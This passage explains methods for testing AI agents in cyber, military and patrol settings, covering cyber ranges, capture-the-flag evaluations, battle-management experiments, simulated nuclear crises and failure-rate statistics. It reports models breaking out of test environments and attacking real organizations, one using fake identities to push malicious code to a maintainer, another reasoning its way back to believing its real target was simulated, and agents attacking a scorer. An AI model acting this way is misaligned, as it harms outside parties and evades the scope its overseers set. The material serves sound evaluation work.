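In an early version, the defender stopped receiving alerts from any machine it cut off. The simulated employees turned machines back on after the defender had shut them down, until the team removed that ability. Some commands never took effect. The machine where the attack began had no monitoring software because of a mistake that nobody noticed during the trials. The defender could therefore never fully expel the attacker, although it could in the simulator.

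None of these experiments ran on a live network. A cautious first step would be to give the agent live alerts but let it only recommend actions, and leave the decisions to human operators. The tester could then count the recommended shutdowns that would have interrupted legitimate work. This test can't show how an attacker would respond to the agent's actions, so it would have to follow the trials on a range rather than replace them.

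### Capture-the-flag exercises and the 32-step range

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the player scores by finding a hidden string of text, the flag, on a computer system with deliberate weaknesses. A program can check the string, so the same exercise can test a language model or supply the reward for training one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, started with hacking exercises. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, describes their limits, including that they are simple and include little of the monitoring that real defenders use. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model solved 73% of expert-level tasks in 2026. No model could complete any before April 2025. Even these expert-level tasks test separate skills, whereas a real attack may require dozens of steps across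 many machines.

AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with four subnets and about 20 machines. The objective is to take sensitive data from a protected database. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish the attack. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones, so a model can get credit for partial progress.

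In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI's later *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

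The Decoder reports that two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, do even better and nearly complete all 32 steps. The range is therefore becoming too easy to be useful for comparing the strongest models, as AISI had warned would happen to tests without defences.

### What the range implies about a defended network

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. The attacker also starts with access to the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks under those conditions, but says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

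The missing defenders matter a lot in a long attack because each step would give them another chance to stop it. If defenders have a chance q of noticing and stopping the attacker at each of the 32 steps, independently, the attacker's chance of finishing without being stopped is (1 − q)³². If q is 2%, that chance is 52%, so a model that completes the undefended range 60% of the time would succeed about 31% of the time. If q is 5%, the chance falls to 19%, and the model would succeed about 12% of the time.

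These detection rates are invented, and a model that had to avoid notice might choose quieter methods. The range gives models no reason to avoid detection, so their attempts there don't show how well they would hide. AISI also found that models were still improving when they reached its compute limit, so the completion counts don't show the most the models can do.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model had an average success rate of 100% on short network-attack tasks but 52% on evading detection. The model did not succeed against fully hardened targets, but Irregular judged that it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

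The next test is to run the same attack with and without a defender. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), one copy of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks a network while another defends it. The attacker succeeded in both scenarios when there was no defender. To predict results against a particular company, a tester should add that company's monitoring tools and response times, and record how long the attacker goes unnoticed and whether it reaches the data.

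### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems.

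All of these runs were capture-the-flag exercises. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but it could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the exercises. The instructions also didn't limit where the model could look for the flag. Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

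The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 noted early that its next action would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In a later assessment, it judged the models much more harshly. It also added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and found no others as severe in a search of about 481 million transcripts. The researchers then restarted the models partway through the original runs with altered evidence. Mythos 5 did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence that the environment was real became unambiguous.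 Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when it saw signs that nobody had authorized it. The internal model may have stopped by chance in the original run, since it continued in most of the repeated runs.

Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on their written reasoning. Testers of any language-model agent should be cautious about such claims too, and should check a stated reason by changing the evidence and seeing whether the action changes.

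AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a range exercise in which AISI deliberately gave seven models internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to deceive a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

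Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These figures don't give a reliable failure rate for either model. One agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within its scope. But AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistake can't fully explain it.

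The Hugging Face case adds a problem with scoring. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, apparently to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. One attacker on KataGo had also exploited the scoring software, but without harming anyone outside the test.

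### What part the training played

Exercise training is one of several possible explanations for the incidents. A model rewarded only for finding flags might learn to keep looking wherever it can reach, which would be a case of goal misgeneralization. But the models had also been instructed to attack something, and in Anthropic's cases they were wrongly told that nothing outside the exercise was reachable.

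Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the cause of its biased reasoning and found no definitive one. Similar reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the exercises weren't directly rewarding it. Adding more training aimed at good behaviour reduced the biased reasoning on a separate test. A more direct experiment would train two copies of a model, one with capture-the-flag exercises and one without, then compare how often each leaves the permitted systems when it can't find the flag.

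### Scoring scope and the decision to stop

A capture-the-flag score doesn't reflect how the agent got the flag, so the tester should write down which systems and methods are in scope, tell the agent, and record every action outside them. Suppose an agent finds the flag in 30 of 50 runs but leaves the permitted systems in 8 runs, including 5 of the successful ones. Its overall success rate is 60%, its success rate within scope is 50%, and it broke the limits in 16% of runs. Reporting these figures separately is better than combining them into one score with penalty points.

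Some tasks should have no permitted solution, so that the right action is to report this and stop. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested models on such a task with mixed signs of simulation and reality. When it built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may not apply to real systems.

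An agent that always gives up would get a perfect score on impossible tasks, so the tester should mix them with solvable tasks that look similar. The exercise should also give the agent a working way to stop. In Anthropic's fourth incident, the model broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. For a defensive agent, the equivalent of an impossible task is a day with ordinary users and no attacker, when any shutdown is a mistake.

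Before each run, someone should try to reach the internet from every machine the agent could use and confirm that all the attempts fail. Running the intended solution from start to finish would also show whether the task is solvable. These checks might have prevented Anthropic's incidents and some of AISI's, but not OpenAI's, because OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. Each run therefore also needs live monitoring that can halt it. AISI's security staff noticed its incident through general monitoring of data leaving its systems, after agents had been acting on the internet for about three days.

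## Testing agents that advise on military plans and security patrols

A commander or head of security can accept, change or ignore an agent's advice, so the result depends on that person as well as on the agent. Results are also rare. A headquarters may write hundreds of war plans without carrying out any of them, and the managers of an airport that has gone ten years without an attack can't tell whether its patrols deterred one. Even when a commander carries out a plan, nobody finds out how the rejected plans would have turned out.

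Testers have to use substitutes for the real outcome. Experts can rate the plans, but they may disagree, prefer plans that resemble their own or all miss the same fault. A simulator can play the plans out, but the result depends on its rules for combat. A comparison with human plans shows only whether the agent did better than the participants, who may have been inexperienced or short of time. Field trials come closest to the intended use, but they are slow and work only for events frequent enough to measure.

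### What people do with bad advice

The quantity that matters to a user is

value of the advice = J(person with the agent) − J(person alone).

*The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls this comparison an uplift study and recommends that defence organizations run it routinely. It can rank tools differently from a test of the agent alone. Suppose one tool produces workable plans 90% of the time, but its mistakes are subtle and officers approve 60% of the bad plans. Six decisions in 100 rest on a bad plan. A second tool is right 80% of the time, but its mistakes are so obvious that officers approve 10% of the bad plans. Two decisions in 100 then rest on a bad plan, so the less accurate tool does less harm.

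These figures are invented, but a tester can measure the real ones by planting faults in some of the plans and recording how often people catch them.

### Training commanders in StarCraft and an Army simulator

*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes two attempts at the US Army Research Laboratory to train an "artificial commander". Both used TigerClaw, a scenario in which a brigade must cross a dry river valley, defeat the enemy and capture certain places.

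The first attempt used StarCraft II with a new map and the game's fantasy units altered to resemble tanks, infantry and artillery. The agent gained 10 points for crossing the valley or destroying an enemy unit, and lost 10 for retreating across it or losing a unit. It trained on 8,000 battles against the game's built-in opponent, then fought 100 test battles, while a human player fought ten. The agent scored slightly higher on average than the human and lost fewer units.

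The second attempt used OpSim, a planning simulator that connects to the Army's command software. Over 44 hours, 39 copies of the program ran 212,000 battles. TigerClaw takes about eight hours in real time, so this was equivalent to up to about 190 years of fighting. In 100 test battles, the agent lost an average of 0.4 units and destroyed 8.4, while a commander that followed rules written by military experts lost about 4 and destroyed 5.4. The agent achieved this by fighting only with its tanks and infantry fighting vehicles and keeping weaker units out of the battle.

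These scores are good, but the agents were only tested in the scenario they had trained in. Ten battles by one person are also a weak baseline. In the OpSim study, the team tested the version that had earned the highest average reward for its own side during training, and that reward may have been high partly because the other side was playing badly at the time. Neither agent advised a human commander, so both studies measured J for an agent commanding alone.

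Larger scenarios are harder to train in. The StarCraft agents needed more than 40 million steps, or about five days on 35 processors, which Goecks and colleagues considered too slow. The number of possible combinations of orders also grows quickly as units are added. A unit in OpSim has 12 possible actions, so ten units have 12¹⁰ combinations, about 62 billion, at every step. One remedy is to split the decisions into levels, with one policy setting goals for groups of units and others working out how to reach them. Scotty Black and Christian Darken of the Naval Postgraduate School have worked on this approach for combat simulations. A tester then has to check each level separately, since a sound goal can fail because of poor execution.

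Another group at the Army laboratory simplified the game instead. Hung, Hare and colleagues (2022), in *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director’s Future Ventures (FY21)*, describe a wargame that leaves out most of the terrain and equipment to focus on cooperation and deception. They point out that in a wargame it is often unclear which action earned a reward. A feint on the first day may be why an attack succeeds on the fifth, or it may have made no difference. They judged the AI of the time "woefully inadequate" for complex decisions, though that was before today's language models.

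### Learning the combat tables

A combat simulator decides who loses what from tables or formulas, and an agent that trains in it will learn whatever those formulas reward. The Lanchester equations, which date from the First World War, are a simple example. Two forces of size x and y shrink at the rates

dx/dt = −b·y and dy/dt = −a·x,

where a and b measure how quickly each soldier on one side eliminates soldiers on the other. It follows that a·x² − b·y² stays constant throughout the fight. Suppose the two sides are equally effective, so a = b. If 100 soldiers meet 100, they wipe each other out. If the 100 can catch the enemy as two separate groups of 50, they have √(100² − 50²), or about 87, left after the first fight and 71 after the second. An agent trained with these equations will learn to divide the enemy.

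A common alternative, meant for unaimed fire, makes each side's losses proportional to x times y, so a·x − b·y stays constant. The 100 soldiers then have 50 left after the first fight and none after the second, so dividing the enemy gains nothing. The agent's tactic helps only under the earlier formula, and testers can't tell from training which formula better describes a real battle.

Goecks and colleagues mention an earlier study by Boron and Darken in which agents learned to fight small engagements under Lanchester rules against a defender that never moved. The principles of war that the agents seemed to follow, such as massing their forces, depended on how much the training discounted later rewards. An observer could have mistaken the effect of this setting for military insight.

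The TigerClaw units had the same weakness. Weapon ranges came from published sources, but the team estimated damage and endurance, aiming for a fight that would challenge both sides. The agent therefore learns which unit beats which from numbers chosen for balance. An early agent also found a simulator fault that let tanks cross terrain meant to be impassable. Goecks and colleagues say that such faults often show up only when someone studies the trained agent's behaviour closely.

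A tester can keep the plan fixed and replay it while varying the combat tables within a range experts consider plausible. If the plan wins 80% of battles when tanks have their estimated strength but only 45% when they are 20% weaker, it depends on an uncertain estimate. Running the plan in a simulator built by another team is a stronger check, because that team is less likely to have made the same convenient assumption.

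### The DASH experiments

In its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), the US Air Force gives software teams about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. Public accounts don't describe how the tools work, and some of the tools may use language models, so the experiments are more useful as examples of how to test advice than as evidence about game-trained agents.

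| Experiment | Task | Teams | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible and allowed against a target | 5 | Decisions seven times faster with tools | Errors "on par" with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 7 | Tools under 10 seconds, people about 16 minutes | "On par" with people; 70% valid for one tool |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generate full plans | 7 | Tools under a minute, people about 19 minutes | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |
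| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 7 | Five or six tasks in the time of one, according to one officer | Not published |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and generate plans | Not published | Not published | Not published |

In the first experiment, battle managers worked through a scenario without tools, then through similar ones with them. In an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reports that work was faster with the tools, which also produced three times as many valid solutions. But because everyone used the tools second, some of the increase in speed may have come from practice. Having half the crews start with the tools would have separated the effect of practice from that of the tools.

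The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that in DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of the 300 would be wrong, and an officer would need 50 minutes to check all 300 at ten seconds each. The published times end when the tool produces its answer, so they exclude the time a commander waits for someone to find one worth using.

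Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, was more cautious than the official release. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said the tools had generated ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three, but that the machine plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle; Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives his example of a plan that used infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. He blamed the two-week schedule for leaving too little time for "checks and balances", according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

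His account and the official one can both be right, because "on par with human performance" doesn't mean much without the human error rate. In DASH 3, fewer than half of the plans people made were viable.

### How much the 97% means

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the most striking figures of the series. In DASH 3, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of people's. This sets the best of several tools against typical human performance, and the Air Force hasn't published the other tools' results or the number of plans behind either percentage. The claim that the tools were "up to 90% faster" also doesn't quite match the times, which fell from 19 minutes to under one, a reduction of about 95%.

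The Air Force judged the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Neither account names the raters or mentions whether they knew which plans came from a machine. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, said the organizers deliberately took participants outside their normal training. Participants had about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand and an hour to solve problems such as protecting a disabled ship. One had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The data were unclassified approximations of what participants normally used.

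The problems were new to the tools as well, and a real war would produce unfamiliar problems under pressure. But the company with the 97% score had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software. A headquarters would have to repeat that work whenever the guidance changed. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating plans is only one of 13 steps towards an order a unit can carry out.

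Henley reports that the DASH 3 simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. The 97% figure therefore doesn't show that the developers had fixed the DASH 2 fault involving infrared weapons and weather.

MASH linked the three tasks, using a different company's tool for each. Errors can add up in such a chain. If each tool is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all three will be right only 73% of the time. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports a marked improvement in the plans during the second week, but the people using the tools were also the expert evaluators, and the developers sat directly behind them. This arrangement helps developers improve the software but is a poor way to evaluate it. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way (*Air Force, Space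 Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley) dates the next experiment to July 2026 and again describes runs with and without tools. Veteran operators wrote the scenarios, and the rules of engagement changed partway through. These changes improve the test, but the account doesn't report what share of the plans were viable.

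### A better way to rate plans

The simplest improvement would be to hide whether each plan came from people, tools or people using tools. Staff could rewrite all the plans in one format and mix them with a few that contain planted faults. Raters who had no part in building the tools would then judge the plans by criteria fixed in advance.

At least two people should rate each plan, because one person's verdict may be little better than a guess. Raw agreement exaggerates how far raters share a standard. Suppose two officers each pass 80% of plans and agree on 74% of them. If they had passed plans at random at that rate, they would still have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, is

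κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which here is 0.06/0.32, or 0.19, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With raters this inconsistent, a difference between 97% and 48% could still be real, but a difference between 80% and 70% would mean very little.

Officers may agree about a plan and still be wrong. If they learned the same doctrine, they may all reject an unusual plan that would work, or all pass a familiar one that an enemy would expect. Testers should therefore also try some of the plans in a wargame against people trying to defeat them.

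Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, told the panel covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine that he prefers narrow uses, in which operators have a fairly good idea of what the answer should look like. Bunch and colleagues similarly advise starting with small problems. Keeping to narrow uses also limits the benefit, since people need the most help with problems too complicated for them to check.

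### Patrols at airports, in ports and in wildlife parks

Security patrols are the area of advice with the best field evidence. Software computed the strategies of the systems described here from a mathematical model or fitted them to past records, without game training or self-play. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether a policy learned in a game will transfer, but they show how to test recommendations on real patrols.

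Suppose one patrol has to protect two airport terminals. Attacking an unguarded terminal is worth 8 to the attacker at A and 4 at B, and attacking a guarded one is worth nothing. If the patrol guards A with probability c and B otherwise, the attacker expects 8(1 − c) from attacking A and 4c from attacking B. The defender does best by setting c = 2/3, which makes these equal. The attacker then expects about 2.67 at either terminal, even after watching the patrols for months. If the patrol always guarded A, the attacker could get 4 by attacking B.

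This schedule has zero exploitability only if the values are right. If B is really worth 8 to the attacker, the schedule lets the attacker gain 5.33, and an even split would have been better.

In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using software called ARMOR to solve larger games of this kind. It randomized checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in the terminals. PROTECT, first used in Boston in 2011, randomized US Coast Guard boat patrols and allowed for attackers who don't always pick the best target. Its developers reported that a Coast Guard team playing the attackers judged the patrols a stronger deterrent after PROTECT was introduced. This is expert opinion, because terrorist attacks on ports are too rare to measure the effect directly.

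The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) uses rangers' records to predict where poachers will set snares. In 2017, Shahrzad Gholami and colleagues published a five-month trial in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth Protected Area, in which rangers patrolled over 450 square kilometres, including areas of high and low predicted risk. The rangers found more snares and snared animals in the high-risk areas than in the low-risk ones. In 2020, Lily Xu and colleagues reported further trials at Murchison Falls in Uganda and the Srepok sanctuary in Cambodia, with areas rated as high, medium or low risk. They concluded that the predictions also held up in these parks.

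The test has to include low-rated areas because rangers find snares only where they look. If they had patrolled only where the model sent them, they could never have shown that a low rating was wrong. The tester also has to account for how far the rangers patrolled. If they find twelve snares in 100 kilometres in one area and four in 20 kilometres in another, the first area has the higher count but the lower rate, at 0.12 snares per kilometre compared with 0.20. Rangers shouldn't know an area's rating, because they may search harder where they expect to find snares.

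Correct predictions don't guarantee a successful patrol strategy. Poachers may move once rangers start following the recommendations, and finding more snares doesn't necessarily mean that fewer animals die. To test the strategy, a park could randomly assign some areas to the recommended patrols and others to the usual ones, then compare how many animals die in each group over several seasons.

### Simulated nuclear crises

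Advice for a nuclear crisis can't be tested in a real one, so the debate is about how much we can learn from a simulation. The systems are language models, and the game is used only to test them.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading models play each other in simulated crises. Each turn, a model had to reflect on the situation, forecast what the other side would do, and act. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. If each of the 21 match-ups was a single game, these figures are 20 and 16 games.

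Panda and Reddie disagree with commentators who took the results as proof that AI in military decision systems would make escalation more likely, and with others who hoped that models could replace the human players in wargames. They argue that a wargame is a way to study human judgment under pressure, so a game between language models provides data about language models rather than people. They credit Payne with making the same distinction.

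Panda and Reddie also suggest that the escalation may come from the models' training texts. Published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down or accepting defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. A model trained on these texts would pick up both biases. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie admit that it is uncertain. It could be tested by training copies of a model on additional material about de-escalation and seeing whether they play differently.

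CSIS puts more weight on simulated decisions. It wants benchmarks to show whether a model is too aggressive before anyone relies on it, and cites its own benchmark, which tests models on scenarios based on real international crises. Its researchers ran a simple search and found that studies of language-model benchmarks rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but that only about 2% concerned defence, mostly cyberattacks and biosecurity. CSIS proposes a shared collection of defence benchmarks, common standards, and tests in which information is missing or communications fail. It would lead the project, so it has an interest in arguing for it, but the shortage of defence benchmarks it describes is real.

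Under both positions, the simulation is evidence about the model. They differ on whether a model that escalates as a player would also recommend escalation as an adviser. A player has been told to represent one side and may be trying to win, while an adviser answers questions from a person who can ask for other options. The models in the hacking exercises also sometimes acted on the belief that their surroundings were simulated, so a model might treat an obvious game differently from a real request.

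Some of this could be tested by giving several models the same crisis twice, once as players and once as advisers to a human team, to see whether the most aggressive players also give the most aggressive advice. Changing the country names, the wording and the signs that it is an exercise would show how stable the recommendations are. Comparing human teams that play with and without the advice would measure its effect on their decisions. Even if the models ranked the same in both roles, the results would come from exercises in which the human participants knew that no cities were at risk.

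## Estimating how often the agent fails

An agent that flies an aircraft or defends a network can attempt its task hundreds of times, so a tester can estimate how often it fails. Nuclear crises are too rare for this kind of testing. Any estimated failure rate needs a margin of error and a description of the situations it covers.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of trials, and no trial affects another. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, the tester asks how large p could be before such a record became unlikely. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

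upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

Lockheed Martin counted 27 successful intercepts in the Have Heat project. Even if the agent never failed an attempt, 27 successes would show with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 10.5%. An agent that fails one time in ten would still succeed in all 27 trials about 6% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure. Supporting the example claim for practice dogfights, that the agent breaches the 500-foot limit in fewer than one fight in 1,000, would take 2,995 fights without a breach.

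A tester who expects occasional failures has to plan for more trials. If the agent fails once, supporting the 1% claim takes 473 trials in total. If the developer then changes the agent to fix the failure, the tester has to restart the count from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different agent.

### Trials that repeat each other

The 27 intercepts took place on eight flights. Intercepts on one flight share the weather, the crew and the state of the sensor, so haze that spoiled one would probably spoil the others. In the extreme case, where every intercept on a flight has the same result, there are only eight independent trials and the upper limit rises to 31%.

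Most cases lie somewhere between. A common approximation is

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where m is the average number of trials per flight and r is the correlation between results on the same flight. If r is 0.5, the 27 intercepts are worth about 12 independent trials, and the limit is 22%. Unfortunately, a tester can't estimate r from a clean record, because all the results are the same. The cautious choice is to count flights instead of intercepts. A better one is to spread the trials over more days, pilots and aircraft.

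Simulators can make this problem much worse. If a frozen policy always picks the same action in the same state, and the simulator starts every run from the same position with the same random numbers, then 10,000 runs will be identical and should count as one trial.

The limit also applies only to the mix of situations the tester drew the trials from. Flight testers choose their test points, starting with the safest, so a series without failures isn't a random sample of what the agent will meet in use.

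### Making rare failures common

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company that considers one at-fault accident worse than losing 100 million miles of faultless driving. To show by ordinary driving that its car is good enough, the company would have to drive at least 100 million miles, and about 300 million by the formula above.

Simulated trials are cheaper than real ones, but random trials can still miss a rare failure. Uesato and colleagues tested an agent that had learned to keep a simulated human body standing. After about 300,000 training episodes, it fell roughly once in 110,000 attempts. A test of 10,000 random attempts would find no falls 91% of the time.

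Importance sampling gets round this by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur, then giving each failure less weight to compensate:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) × cᵢ, with w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

Here cᵢ is 1 if trial i fails and 0 if it doesn't, p(x) is how often situation x occurs in use, and q(x) is how often the tester simulates it.

Suppose strong gusts occur on 1% of a drone's flights, and the drone crashes on 20% of those flights and on no others. Its crash rate is 0.2%, so 1,000 ordinary simulated flights would contain about two crashes. If the tester puts gusts in half of the 1,000 flights, about 100 will end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.2%. An ordinary simulation would need about 55,000 flights to be as precise.

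### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

In the drone example, the tester already knew that gusts were dangerous. Uesato and colleagues instead trained a neural network to find the dangerous situations. They used records from earlier in the same agent's training, when it failed much more often, because the finished agent failed too rarely for the network to learn from. The network takes a starting situation and a stage of training, and predicts the probability of failure, f.

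To find a failure quickly, the tester draws many ordinary starts, runs the agent from the one with the highest f, and repeats. To estimate a rate, the tester draws an ordinary start and runs the agent from it with probability √f, which gives the most precise estimate if f is correct. A start with f = 0.25 has a 50% chance of being used, and one with f = 0.0001 has a 1% chance. The tester then weights each failure in proportion to 1/√f.

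The table shows how many episodes each method needed. The search figures are medians for five agents. The estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

| Task | Find a failure, random starts | Find a failure, with predictor | Estimate the rate, random starts | Estimate the rate, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
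| Standing upright | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The search for a failure needed far fewer episodes, with median reductions of 198-fold and 3,100-fold. The reductions for estimating a failure rate were only 14-fold and 34-fold, because a search can stop at one failure while an estimate has to cover every kind. Time also fell by a smaller factor than the number of episodes. For the standing agent, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, but training the predictor took another 70 minutes.

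Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the starting conditions that had led to failures in training. This method needs no predictor, and it cut the median number of episodes needed to find a failure in the standing task to about 10,000. It found no failures for one of the five agents, presumably because that agent had learned to handle those starting conditions but not similar ones.

### When the predictor misses a kind of failure

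Suppose the drone also crashes on 0.1% of calm flights, which nobody expected, so its true crash rate is 0.3%. If the tester still simulates 500 gusty flights and 500 calm ones, there is a 61% chance that no calm flight crashes and the estimate stays near 0.2%. If one does crash, its weight is 0.99/0.5, or 1.98, so it adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimate. The method is right on average, but most testers who used it once would report too low a rate and see nothing wrong.

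Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They point out that a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate the danger, which helps. They also designed the predictor for the standing task to give higher probabilities to unfamiliar starts. They suggest running ordinary random trials alongside the weighted ones, and using the random trials for the estimate if those trials find several failures. This takes at most twice as many trials as random testing alone.

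The method depends on the finished agent failing in ways similar to its predecessors. That was true of KataGo's weakness to rings, but not of the standoffs it began to lose once it couldn't pass freely. A predictor trained on the original KataGo's losses would probably have rated those standoffs as safe.

### Finding the likeliest failure

Sometimes a failure needs a whole sequence of events, such as two pilots turning towards each other at the wrong moments. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used reinforcement learning to search for the most probable sequence that ends in a failure. Their learner controls the disturbances in the simulator, and its reward has three parts:

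- At each step, it gets the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose.
- If the run ends in a failure, it gets a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends safely, it gets a penalty equal to the distance by which the failure was missed.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the best-scoring failure is the most probable one. A crash that needs ten gusts, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about one in 1,000. It would score higher than a crash that needs a single one-in-a-million gust.

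Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. The learner treated the system as a black box, so it would work the same way on a game-trained agent. It controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no instructions to follow, and found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. Ordinary sampling of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. In some of the three-aircraft cases, all three pilots received the same instruction and so gained no vertical separation. The developers knew of this fault and were working on it.

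The 18% is not a failure rate, because the search tried to find a failure in every encounter. A later version of ACAS X had a near-collision in about 0.017% of nearly six million simulated encounters based on the same model of air traffic. The search also relies on assumed probabilities. The simulator left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, so Lee and colleagues think some of the sudden manoeuvres the search found are even rarer than their model implies.

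A version of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for cases where only one fails. Across 2,700 encounters, it found 28 flight paths on which only ACAS X had a near-collision and 39 on which only the older system, TCAS, did. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the search to cars, and reports that deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by the tree search used for aircraft, and found them more efficiently.

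### Correcting many simulations with a few real trials

All these estimates describe failures in the simulator. Paired runs can show whether a simulator ranks policies correctly, and prediction-powered inference uses similar pairs to correct its average. The tester draws situations at random from the intended use, simulates all of them, and picks some at random to run for real as well. Then

estimate = average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) on the pairs.

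Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulations. The tester then runs 50 other situations both in simulation and in reality, and the agent succeeds in 88% of the simulated runs and 74% of the real ones. Its estimated real-world success rate is 0.90 + (0.74 − 0.88), or 0.76.

An approximate 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(s_d²/n + s_f²/N),

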